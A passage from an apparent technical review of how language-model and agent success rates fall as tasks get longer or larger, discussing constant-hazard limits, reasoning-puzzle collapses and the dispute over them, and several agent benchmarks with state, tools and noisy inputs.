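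Even these results describe what happens within a task only if its opening steps are as hard as they would be in a shorter task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Final results alone usually can't show whether it holds. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of 24-step tasks and 50% of 48-step tasks. Those scores don't show whether it gets through the first 24 steps of the longer tasks 80% of the time and then fails more often in the second half, or gets through them only 65% of the time because the longer tasks are harder from the start.

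### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model must multiply the previous number by an entry from one list, add an entry from another, and report the result. Each problem has a 24-step and a 48-step version, and the first 24 steps are the same in both. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length.

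The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the task had 24 steps, but in 72% (573 of 800) when it had 48, even though the calculations in those first 24 steps were identical. It did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 problems, better on 17 and the same on 18. Further comparisons on new problems showed gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made no mistakes on the first 24 steps in a trial, so Zhao gave it tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the 96-step task than in the 48-step task. In 69 of the 800 runs of the longer task, it gave no readable answer, which counted as failure. Counting all 69 as correct would still leave a gap of at least 22.8 points.

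To find the cause, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered the score by 11.5 points, and asking for more steps had little effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of the 31.5-point drop, and asking for more steps accounted for another 11.4, part of which may come from the unreadable answers. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input, far fewer than such models can take in. They also led it to write 1.4 times as much, so the errors could come from finding the right entry or from carrying out a longer chain of reasoning.

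A length effect like this makes the performance curve steeper. Assuming all the problems are equally hard, Qwen3-8B would have completed 76% of the 48-step tasks if it had kept its 87% success rate on each half. At 72% on each half, it would complete only 51%. The drop from doubling the task is then 36 points instead of 11, well above the limit for a constant hazard. More generally, if doubling a task also doubles the error rate at each step, the expected number of errors quadruples, and the limit rises to 47 points.

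Qwen3-8B did even worse than that, because it was more likely to fail in the second half of a long task than in the first. In the first experiment's 48-step runs, the share still free of errors fell by at least 49 percentage points between step 24 and step 48. The later calculations were no harder. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct 24th value, the model failed in only 1.4% to 4.6% of cases in each block of six steps, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task. Splitting a long task into shorter ones might therefore prevent some of the drop, provided that something checks the value passed from each task to the next.

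These results come from two open models doing one kind of arithmetic, and neither was working as an agent. Longer software tasks may begin with longer instructions and more files to consult. If they do, METR's curves combine the effect of more steps with the effect of harder steps, and final scores can't separate the two. Song and Cai's simulated tasks are more directly relevant here because they vary how much an agent has to keep track of.

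### How error correction changes the curve

The *q*ⁿ formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent can often notice a mistake and go back. If it repairs nine errors in ten, an error rate of 1% per step does no more harm than a rate of 0.1%. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the curve takes ten times as many steps to fall by the same amount. Doubling the number of steps can still lower the success rate by 25 points, because the chance of failure at each step is lower but still constant.

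The drop per doubling can also shrink, but only if repair improves as the task goes on. For example, a programmer who writes automatic tests along the way will catch more of the mistakes made later. This may partly explain why success falls so slowly for people, though the mixture of people and tasks could also explain it. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in AI time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If newer models also got better at repair over the course of a task, their fitted *k* should be lower. Ord reports that *k* has changed little over the years, and that progress has come from a lower hazard throughout the task.

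Letting an agent retry a whole task from scratch raises its success rate, but can also make that rate fall more sharply as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent can tell whether its finished work is correct and gets a second attempt if it isn't. A 50% chance of success becomes 75%, and the 25% chance on a task twice as long becomes 44%. Doubling the task length now lowers the success rate by 31 percentage points instead of 25, and the largest possible drop is 35 points. Testers who use the 25-point limit therefore need to know whether the system retries whole tasks, because with retries the drop can exceed that limit even when the hazard is constant.

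Agents can also become worse at correcting their errors as a task demands more of them. Suppose an agent repairs nine in ten errors while it can consult a full record of its work, but none once the record outgrows its memory. If that happens in a 100-step task, the success rate falls from 90% to 37%, although the agent makes mistakes as often as before. A tenfold rise in mistakes would lower the success rate by about the same amount, so testers can tell which problem occurred only by counting errors and repairs separately.

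## Controlled experiments: reasoning puzzles of increasing size

Puzzles are convenient for finding sharp drops in performance because a tester can enlarge a puzzle without changing its rules and a program can check every move. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used puzzles to test *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The models reliably solved small puzzles but failed at nearly all of the large ones. Critics blamed the design of the test, and later experiments have settled part of that dispute.

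### The Apple puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single gap, and may never move backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and an actor may be near another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

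The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each size 25 times. A simulator replayed the answer, and one illegal move counted as failure. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to nearly zero, at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle:

| Puzzle | Moves needed at size *n* | Typical size at collapse | Moves at that size |
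|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 8 disks | 255 |
| Checker Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | grows roughly in line with *n* | 3 pairs | 11 |

The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near-perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the model failed partly because the puzzle was unfamiliar.

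Accumulated errors explain only part of the Hanoi result. If "near-perfect" on five disks means 95%, the same error rate per move would give 66% on eight disks. The actual score was close to zero, so the error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Claude also got more than 100 moves right on ten disks but made its first mistake within 50 moves on 12, even though the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire shortest solution for ten. The models were free to take longer routes, so the comparison isn't exact, but the pattern resembles Zhao's finding that identical calculations go wrong more often inside a longer task.

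Shojaee and colleagues compared each reasoning model with its ordinary version. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model failed on large ones.

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote out more reasoning at first, then less as accuracy approached zero, even though most answers were far below the length limit. The fall was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

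Putting a solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models couldn't carry out steps reliably even when they knew them. That inference is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, where the method directly generates the moves. It is weaker for Checker Jumping, where the method was to try every possible move and back up from dead ends, so a model following it still has to search for the solution.

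### Were the puzzles at fault?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design.

One objection was that the models reached their output limit. In a replication, a model cut short its list of Hanoi moves, writing that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". But at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write. In the corrected version of the comment, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

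Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that only cut its list short should have produced correct moves and then stopped. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their reply addresses hard output limits, but a model could still stop working out the moves and guess. This would produce both the early mistakes and the drop in reasoning.

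Lawsen also objected to the all-or-nothing scoring, which lets very rare errors ruin a long answer. In reply, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. That doesn't really answer the objection, since a model can make mistakes without any randomness. The short puzzles are better evidence against it. If errors were independent, a 5% score on an 11-move crossing would mean that the model got about one move in four wrong, which is far from rare.

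Lawsen's most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The original experiment included such puzzles and scored every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed them. The remaining results still show a collapse, because most models failed with three pairs, which is solvable. The impossible puzzles only made the run of zero scores look longer than the evidence justified.

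Another problem was that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, even though the simulator accepted any valid solution, which is much easier to find. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest.

Researchers at Spain's CSIC-UPM Center for Automation and Robotics repeated Apple's key experiments. According to The Decoder, they largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed the interpretation. Taking the debate as a whole, it seems that the collapse was real but the experiment didn't establish its cause.

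### Searching deeper graphs

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRD, a test that avoids most of these faults. Every problem has a solution, and the work needed to find it doesn't grow exponentially. The model gets a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered points and must find a route from a start to a goal.

They measured load by *lookahead*, the number of rounds of outward search needed to tell which first step is right. If two paths leave the start and each is 100 links long, a searcher has to follow them almost to the end to learn which one reaches the goal, so the lookahead is about 100. If only one path leaves the start, the lookahead is 1 however long the path is.

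The graphs in the hard set of NLGraph, an older benchmark, have at least 26 points, but so many links that the average lookahead is no more than about 1.8. On this set, o3-mini found a correct route 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%, which made such problems look nearly solved. Lookahead in DeepRD ranges from 2 to 800, with ten problems for each combination of lookahead and number of roads leaving the start.

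Accuracy on DeepRD fell abruptly to zero for every model. The two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, failed first. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini failed at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, or less when more roads left the start. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run the larger o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it solved one problem in ten with two roads and none with more. The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, and they wrote less as the lookahead grew, as did the models Apple tested.

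The models seem to struggle with repeatedly finding the next link in a long shuffled list. On chains, where every point has only one way onward, they lasted longer but still failed at large depths. When the links were listed in travelling order, all the models were near-perfect. In 15 of 20 cases where DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported that no route existed, its working showed that it had overlooked a link in the list. Its later steps were usually consistent with the mistake, so a single oversight led to a wrong answer.

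Rameshkumar and colleagues also turned the graphs into simple proofs with invented words, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and asked only for the next step. Here the reasoning models collapsed earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. Their scores then levelled off at the guessing rate, about 50% with two options and 25% with four. A tester who defines a cliff as a fall below 20% would miss both collapses, so the cut-off has to account for the guessing rate.

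#### How often real problems pass the threshold

To see whether these thresholds matter in practice, Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in large collections of real data. In a knowledge graph drawn from Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so only about one pair of points in a hundred exceeds the level where the models start to fail. The figure is the same for a pool of 24 other datasets. But in NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median is 16 steps and the 75th percentile is 32. By that measure, between a quarter and a half of real proofs would be in or beyond the range where the models collapsed.

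The second comparison is rough because it counts each line of a written proof as one unit of lookahead, when a line in a textbook may need no search or a great deal. The first comparison picks pairs of points evenly, but people don't ask questions that way. A service that mostly gets hard questions would exceed the threshold much more often than one time in a hundred.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested the models on real proofs by changing one line and asking them to find the error. Accuracy again fell sharply with length. But the models also reported errors in unaltered proofs, and some of the dataset is noisy, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from length.

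### One move at a time

If the models fail because they lose track of the puzzle, showing them its current state after every move should help. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time through a software tool, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models could also see all their previous moves.

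The models collapsed on smaller puzzles when they worked step by step than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. As disks were added, they increasingly returned to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, when they came back to a position, they continued the same way as on an earlier visit about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing the whole solution can rely on solutions memorised in training. In the step-by-step version, one wrong move leaves the model in a position that few textbooks show.

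This evidence is suggestive at best, because Su and colleagues ran each model only once per setting and the models that used the tool had no reasoning mode. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that poor record-keeping alone caused the collapse Apple reported.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, got better results from a different kind of step-by-step test. They put the winning strategy in the prompt and started a new conversation for each move, showing the model only the current position, so earlier mistakes could not confuse it. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step, low enough for a majority vote over repeated attempts to correct the errors.

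Checker Jumping was different because the errors were concentrated in a few steps. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got those steps wrong more than half the time, while most other steps had almost no errors. GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting had the same problem at 15. Voting doesn't help on such steps, because the wrong answer wins. These steps also show how performance can drop sharply while average accuracy per step stays high. If ten steps each fail half the time, the chance of finishing the puzzle is less than one in a thousand, even if the other 200 or so steps never fail.

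The hard steps differed between models, so they probably don't come from the puzzle itself. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of them by having the model predict eight moves ahead when its first answers disagreed, and combining forecasts made from neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's limit from 11 checkers of each colour to 13. GPT-5.2 succeeded 80% of the time with 17, which takes 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed at 24 moves, but they weren't given the winning strategy or a separate conversation for each move.

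### Do newer models still collapse?

Utsho and colleagues compared GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro with four other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nine kinds of puzzle, each with five or six levels of difficulty. The two newer models usually kept solving puzzles at higher levels than the others. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all its tests, and Gemini 3 Pro passed over 70%. Averaged over all models and puzzles, scores fell most between the third and fourth levels. A model that did well on one puzzle could still do badly on another. Most models failed 3-SAT-style logic puzzles from the third level on. GPT-5 Pro solved them up to the sixth level but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth.

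These levels are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of disks, pairs or clauses at each one. It also doesn't report how many times each model tried. Its checking programs test whether an answer obeys the rules, but not whether the puzzle has a solution, so all six models may have failed the hardest water-measuring puzzle because its target was impossible. The program for Checker Jumping also accepts jumps over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid. The study is decent evidence that newer models do better, but it doesn't reliably show where their thresholds are.

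*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports some drops for GPT-5 that look sharper. On the logic puzzles Tents, Light Up, Keen and Dominosa, GPT-5 solved all five examples at each of the three easier levels and none at the hardest. A model with a true success rate of 50% at two neighbouring levels would go from five out of five to none only about once in a thousand times, so luck is unlikely to explain these drops. But the levels are only labels ("normal", "hard"), and load could increase a lot from one to the next.

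The same results show that effort doesn't always fall when performance collapses. When GPT-5 failed the hardest Mosaic puzzles, its average output dropped from about 21,900 tokens to 8,900, but on Keen it nearly tripled, from 13,800 to 40,000.

Results on logical proofs are similarly mixed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write, check and complete proofs, and used a program to mark the results. The problems and answers are only a few pages long, so output limits can't explain the failures. The leading models did well on several basic tasks, but the hardest tasks remain far from solved. Models also often made faulty inferences in their proofs that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own. This is another sign that a model can get a step wrong within a longer task even when it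 can judge that step correctly in isolation.

Without code, the threshold still exists, though it has moved. GPT-5 Pro got through all six levels of the 3-SAT-style puzzles, but accuracy that stays high over the tested range may still drop beyond it, as claude-fable-5's did in the letter-counting test.

#### With code

Letting a model answer with code can remove the threshold on some of these puzzles. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Listing the solution itself would take 32,767 moves. The program is the same length for 15 disks as for three, so adding disks no longer adds to the model's work.

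Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that writing one doesn't show whether a model can reason through the steps. This is a reasonable defence of their experiment, which tested unaided reasoning. It matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy a system that can run code. They should test the system with the tools it will have.

Code should also solve the DeepRD graph problems, since a standard search program finds a route quickly at any lookahead. The DeepRD proof problems are in ordinary language, which Rameshkumar and colleagues think makes them harder to solve this way, but the generator uses only eight sentence patterns, and a short script could turn those back into a list of links. Being able to run code should help much less with Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof problems, which they chose because a model can't easily hand them over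 to a program.

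## Controlled experiments: software agents with more tools, state and steps

A software agent has to keep track of an environment that its own actions change. It edits files, books appointments and queries databases, and each step may depend on the results of earlier ones. Researchers have tested agents with more things to track, longer tasks, more tools, more text and less reliable tools. Performance fell abruptly in some of these experiments and gradually in others.

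### Keeping track of a changing world

Song and Cai built three simulators. In GraphNav, the agent walks through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls tools that need the outputs of earlier tools. In StatefulPuzzle, it moves objects between rooms and containers to meet subgoals in order.

The experimenters varied how much the agent had to track (*state size*) and how many conditions a step depended on (*state dependency*). In StatefulPuzzle, state size is the number of rooms, containers and items. They combined four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 40) with four levels of dependency (1, 2, 4 and 6) and ran the agent 100 times on each of the 16 combinations, for up to 40 steps a run. At every step the agent chose an action and then updated a written record of the world, which the experimenters could check against the true state stored in the simulator.

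In StatefulPuzzle, an agent running Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5 and never at size 20 or above. At size 10, its success varied with the level of dependency. In GraphNav, success fell as either size or dependency rose. ToolDAG was harder, and extra dependency lowered success there even at size 5.

The observed drop between neighbouring settings must be roughly 45 points to pass Song and Cai's statistical test for a true drop of more than 30 points. That is a demanding threshold, but the sizes double from one setting to the next, so even a fairly ordinary decline can produce a large drop.

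The full range of sizes is better evidence. The agent's success rate fell from 100% at size 5 to 0% at size 20, with 100 runs at each size. A constant risk per item allows a drop of at most 25 percentage points per doubling, or 50 points over this range. For accumulated errors to explain the result, the expected number of errors would have to rise about a hundredfold while the state size rose fourfold, which is faster than the cube of the state size.

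The 40-step limit is a possible flaw. Larger puzzles may need more than 40 steps, which would make them impossible to solve under the limit, and Song and Cai don't give the length of the shortest solution at each size. The limit can't explain why Haiku's success collapsed near size 14, because another model kept succeeding on larger puzzles, but it could partly explain why both models tested in ToolDAG scored zero at the largest sizes.

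The choice of environment also favoured a sharp result. Before the main experiment, Song and Cai ran two models ten times at each level of dependency in each candidate environment. An environment qualified only if success changed steadily in one direction, both models showed the same trend, and each model had a drop of at least 20 points, or two runs out of ten, between neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle qualified. The larger experiment reduces the risk that the result was due to chance in the pilot, but it can't show how common sharp drops are, because Song and Cai picked an environment with large ones. This selection is less of a concern for the clearest drop in the main experiment, which came from state size, because the pilots varied dependency.

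A finer scan, with dependency at its lowest level, located the threshold for four models:

| Model | State size at the threshold |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |

These numbers don't support Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models reach the boundary later. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini had a higher threshold than GPT-4o, although it is the smaller and cheaper version. Both models are from 2024, and both had higher thresholds than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from 2025. Success in this experiment also requires the model to write its record in a fixed format, so the threshold may partly reflect how well each model suits this agent design. Song and Cai caution that the thresholds apply to the combination of model and agent and aren't universal limits.

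### Losing the true state before making an invalid move

Song and Cai also used the written record to see what went wrong first. In runs that had collapsed near the threshold, they counted the world state as lost once the record's agreement with the truth, averaged over several steps, fell below half. The loss came before the agent's first invalid action in 71% to 78% of these runs, depending on the environment and model. Both happened at the same step in 22% to 26%, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. The median lead was two steps in all three environments and for both models.

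For Haiku in StatefulPuzzle, the record was on average 84% right three steps before the first invalid action, 68% right two steps before, 51% right one step before and 39% right at the action itself. Accuracy probably varied widely between runs. The median lead of two steps suggests that about half the records were already less than half right two steps before the action. Unless some of those records had recovered by then, the other half must have averaged at least 86% right. Some agents' records were therefore mostly wrong well before the first invalid action, while others went wrong only shortly before it.

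Song and Cai say their phase-transition account predicts this order of events, and they contrast that account with a gradual build-up of errors. The order is good evidence about where the trouble starts, but a deteriorating record is itself a build-up of errors. A wrong entry stays until something corrects it, and the agent relies on it to interpret what happens next, so one mistake makes the next more likely. The hazard therefore rises during the run, and performance falls more steeply than it would under a constant hazard.

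A more direct test would be to replace the agent's record with the true state after every step and see whether the threshold moved. If it did, losing track of the world state would be a cause of the collapse as well as an early sign of it. Song and Cai don't report such a test.

### Adding subtasks in four domains

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer by inserting steps that no solver could skip or by joining separate tasks into one. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers web navigation, operating-system commands, database queries and simulated robot arms. They collected more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

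Success dropped sharply in every domain, but at different points. On web tasks it collapsed after very few added subtasks. On operating-system and database tasks it held at a moderate level for longer. With the robot arms, it fell steeply at the first extension:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

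Neither model's first drop quite meets the test for a cliff when β is 80% and α is 20%, but accumulated errors are still a poor explanation for the drops. If the error rate were constant, the second-level tasks would need about 12 times as many chances for error as the shortest tasks to explain GPT-5-mini's drop, and about 36 times as many to explain Claude's. These multiples are rough because the scores appear to come from only nine tasks, each tried three times.

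It seems more likely that the longer tasks allowed new kinds of mistake. The model had to write its whole plan in advance, using four basic actions, and couldn't see the results as the plan ran. In one failed run, the plan had an arm grasp a second cube while it was still holding the first, a mistake that is impossible in a task with one cube. An agent that could see the arm could easily notice and fix this mistake.

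#### How the task sets affect the curve

Wang and colleagues describe their task sets as nested: each level contains all the tasks from the level below plus some longer ones. Scoring each set as a whole understates how sharply performance drops on the added tasks, so a steep fall in the overall score means an even steeper fall on those tasks. Suppose an agent solves ten short tasks and fails everything longer, and the testers add ten longer tasks at each level. Its scores will be 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, even though it failed every added task.

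The robot scores probably don't work this way. GPT-5-mini solved 93% of the shortest tasks. If those tasks had stayed in the set, the set would have had to grow more than twelvefold for the score to drop to 7%. Wang and colleagues also write that each score covers tasks with the same number of subtasks, which would avoid the flattening.

The choice of tasks may have the opposite effect. For the web and operating-system domains, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a first run. A task that the model solves half the time has an even chance of being selected, and the model will then fail it half the time on a repeat. If the curve starts from that first run, part of the first drop comes from chance successes that were not repeated. The database results are limited by sample size, since the failure analysis includes only 84 runs from that domain.

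#### Different models fail for different reasons

A language model classified the cause of each failure, and its classifications agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40 runs. Planning errors were the most common cause for both models. Memory limits accounted for 18% of the GPT model's failures but 2% of Claude's. On operating-system tasks, 44% of Claude's failures came from the environment, for example when a command failed and the agent continued as if it had worked.

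Loss of world state may be more common than the figures for memory suggest. An agent that misses an error message has a false picture of its surroundings, even if it remembers everything it has read. Song and Cai would count both forgetting and missing an error message as a loss of world state, but better memory would help only with forgetting.

### Gentler declines with more tools and turns

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, found that Claude Opus 4.5's performance fell much more gradually as tasks involved more tools and turns. Its score dropped about twice as much between one turn and seven as it did between one tool and seven. A turn here is a group of tool calls that can run at the same time, so a seven-turn task has seven successive stages, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones.

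The score falls less over turns than it would if every turn carried the same risk of failure as a one-turn task. At that constant risk, the one-turn score of 82.3 would fall to about 26 at seven turns, but the actual score was 51.2. Naik and colleagues used different scenarios at each length, and the longer ones may contain easier steps, so this doesn't show that agents get more reliable as they go along. The seven-turn score is also based on relatively few cases, because most scenarios need only one to three turns.

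The range of loads is short, too, and a gentle decline up to seven tools doesn't rule out a collapse at 70.

Nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's errors were failures to make a required tool call, while only about 1% were calls in the wrong order. Naik and colleagues added software that checks each proposed call and lets the agent revise it up to twice. This fixed 30 of 151 failed scenarios (about 20%) and broke only 2 of 429 successful ones, so at least those 30 failures came from errors the agent could correct once they were pointed out.

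### More text to read

A task can also become harder because its surroundings contain more information. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the instructions the same and varied only the amount of information. In one task, the agent must find every final exam mentioned on a course website and in emails, and list them in a spreadsheet. The testers can add courses, messages and distractions without changing the request.

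The experiment measured load as the number of tokens the agent would need to read. At each load, each model attempted five versions of each of 15 tasks, or 75 attempts. The table includes a row for a hypothetical agent with a constant risk of error per token.

| Tokens to read (thousands) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 84% | 65% | 45% | 34% | 15% |
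| Constant risk, starting at 94% | 94% | 88% | 78% | 61% | 48% | 37% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 71% | 60% | 52% | 44% | 39% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 80% | 61% | 45% | 16% | 11% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4.5's scores are close to what a constant risk of failure would produce, although Zeng and colleagues describe performance as dropping sharply. GPT-5.2's scores declined even more slowly.

DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest to a sharp drop, falling from 45% to 16% when the load rose by half. This may be partly because the model can take in only 130,000 tokens at once, including its own earlier steps, and the test software discards the oldest text beyond that. Claude Opus 4.5 has a limit of 200,000 tokens, so it can't hold everything in the largest version of a task either.

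Agents also stopped looking too early. Most models made more tool calls as the amount of information grew to 96,000 tokens, but after that the number levelled off. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop that stocked more than 200, found none that met the criteria, and concluded that the shop had none. Similarly, the reasoning models in Apple's puzzle experiments wrote less as the puzzles became too hard. Other agents found the right information and then garbled it. One read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

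Code helped here as well. When Zeng and colleagues let models call tools from inside a program, GPT-5.2's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 39% to 49%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 11% to 24%. A program can go through every page of results and return only the matches, so the model has much less to read. But Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 34% to 27% when it ran inside Anthropic's agent framework, apparently because it launched helper agents without giving them the tools they needed.

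### Unreliable tools

Real software services return advertisements, notices and error messages along with the data an agent needs. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) introduces WildAGTEval, a test that adds such complications to 86 software functions. When the test added one complication at a time, the average share of correct calls across ten models fell from 62% to 55%. Irrelevant information caused the largest drop, from 60% to 47%. In one conversation, a user asked for details of the fifth and seventh recipes on a list, and the agent instead looked up two sponsored recipes that it had correctly left off the list earlier.

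The paper reports that irrelevant information lowered scores by 27.3%, but this divides the loss by the lower score. Measured against the original score, the drop is 21%. When complications accumulated over a conversation, the reported decline averaged 34.3% and reached 63.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If those figures use the same formula, the declines from the original scores are about 26% and 39%. These declines were spread over several added complications, so they look more like a gradual decline than a sharp drop.

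Testing one complication at a time didn't show which model would perform best with several. Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning had the highest average in the single-complication test, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up best when complications accumulated.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on retail tasks with a far larger collection of 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the whole collection and has to search it, and each search returns at most 30 tools. Every task needs at least five tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the 327 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 52%.

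They then replaced some useful tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. Some replacements returned an error message. Others silently returned a wrong value, such as a refund status of "tuna", or did a related but different job. GPT-5.4's success rate fell as more routes were closed, to about 30% when only one was left and to 11% when that one was the longest.

The paper's headline result, a fall in success from 51.9% to 11.4%, combines the effects of faulty tools and a longer task. Accumulated errors could explain the last part of the fall, from 30% to 11%. With a constant risk of failure per step, success would fall that much if the route became about 1.8 times as long.

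Silent faults did more harm than the other two kinds. Agents never fed an error message into a later tool call, but they reused the false value from a silent fault 42% of the time. Tools that did the wrong job made up at most 3% of the replacement tools they called. An irrelevant tool with an accurate description seems less dangerous than a tool that looks right but returns false data.

Agents rarely recovered from an unhelpful step, even without the added faults. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, it made some progress, took a step that didn't help, and never made progress again. In 78% of the unhelpful calls made by the four models that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. Prompting agents to continue after a wrong answer raised most models' success by less than five points. GPT-5.4 explicitly gave up in 77% of its failures, although it had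 been told that every task had a solution.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest models in these experiments. More recent models may well cope with higher loads, but gpt-4o-mini outperformed the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

### Why some declines are steeper

Dependency can turn a slightly worse record into a much lower success rate. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and each step succeeds only if the facts it relies on are right in the agent's record. If a larger state lowers the accuracy of each fact from 99% to 95%, success changes as follows, assuming independent errors:

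| Facts needed per step | Success at 99% accuracy | Success at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 6 | 55% | 5% |

The same small loss of accuracy causes a drop of 30 points in the first case and 50 in the second. The drop is larger still if wrong entries lead to more wrong entries, as they can in Song and Cai's simulators. The single-complication test in *Beyond Perfect APIs* prevents this by giving the agent a correct history before each call, which may be one reason the declines in that test are small.

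Feedback can make performance decline more gradually if the agent uses it. The robot planners in HORIZON got no feedback, and their success fell steeply at the first extension. The agents in LOCA-bench could see the result of every tool call, and their performance mostly declined gradually. The agents in PlanBench-XL also saw their results but rarely recovered, partly because a false value can look like a normal answer.

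Some of the contrast comes from how the experimenters scored the tests. *Beyond Perfect APIs* gives credit for individual calls, so one mistake lowers the score only a little. Song and Cai count only finished tasks. They also generated their puzzles from a few templates and controlled the load closely, so most runs at one setting were about equally hard and tended to fail at about the same load. LOCA-bench and GuardianAgentBench average over more varied tasks, which can hide sharp drops in individual tasks. To find out how much of the difference is real, researchers would need to plot each task in those benchmarks separately, with enough repeated runs to tell a sudden drop from chance.

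## Controlled experiments: unfamiliar environments

An AI system can also fail in surroundings that are unfamiliar but no more crowded than usual. A robot arm that reliably picks up a bottle may miss it once someone moves the bottle across the table, even though the task still involves one bottle and one movement. Researchers have tested robot arms in altered scenes and language models in unfamiliar games.

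### Measuring novelty

Novelty depends on what a system has already encountered, so the same scene may be new to one model and routine for another. This makes novelty harder to measure than the number of obstacles or tokens, which anyone can count without knowing anything about the system. Outsiders seldom know exactly what is in a large model's training data.

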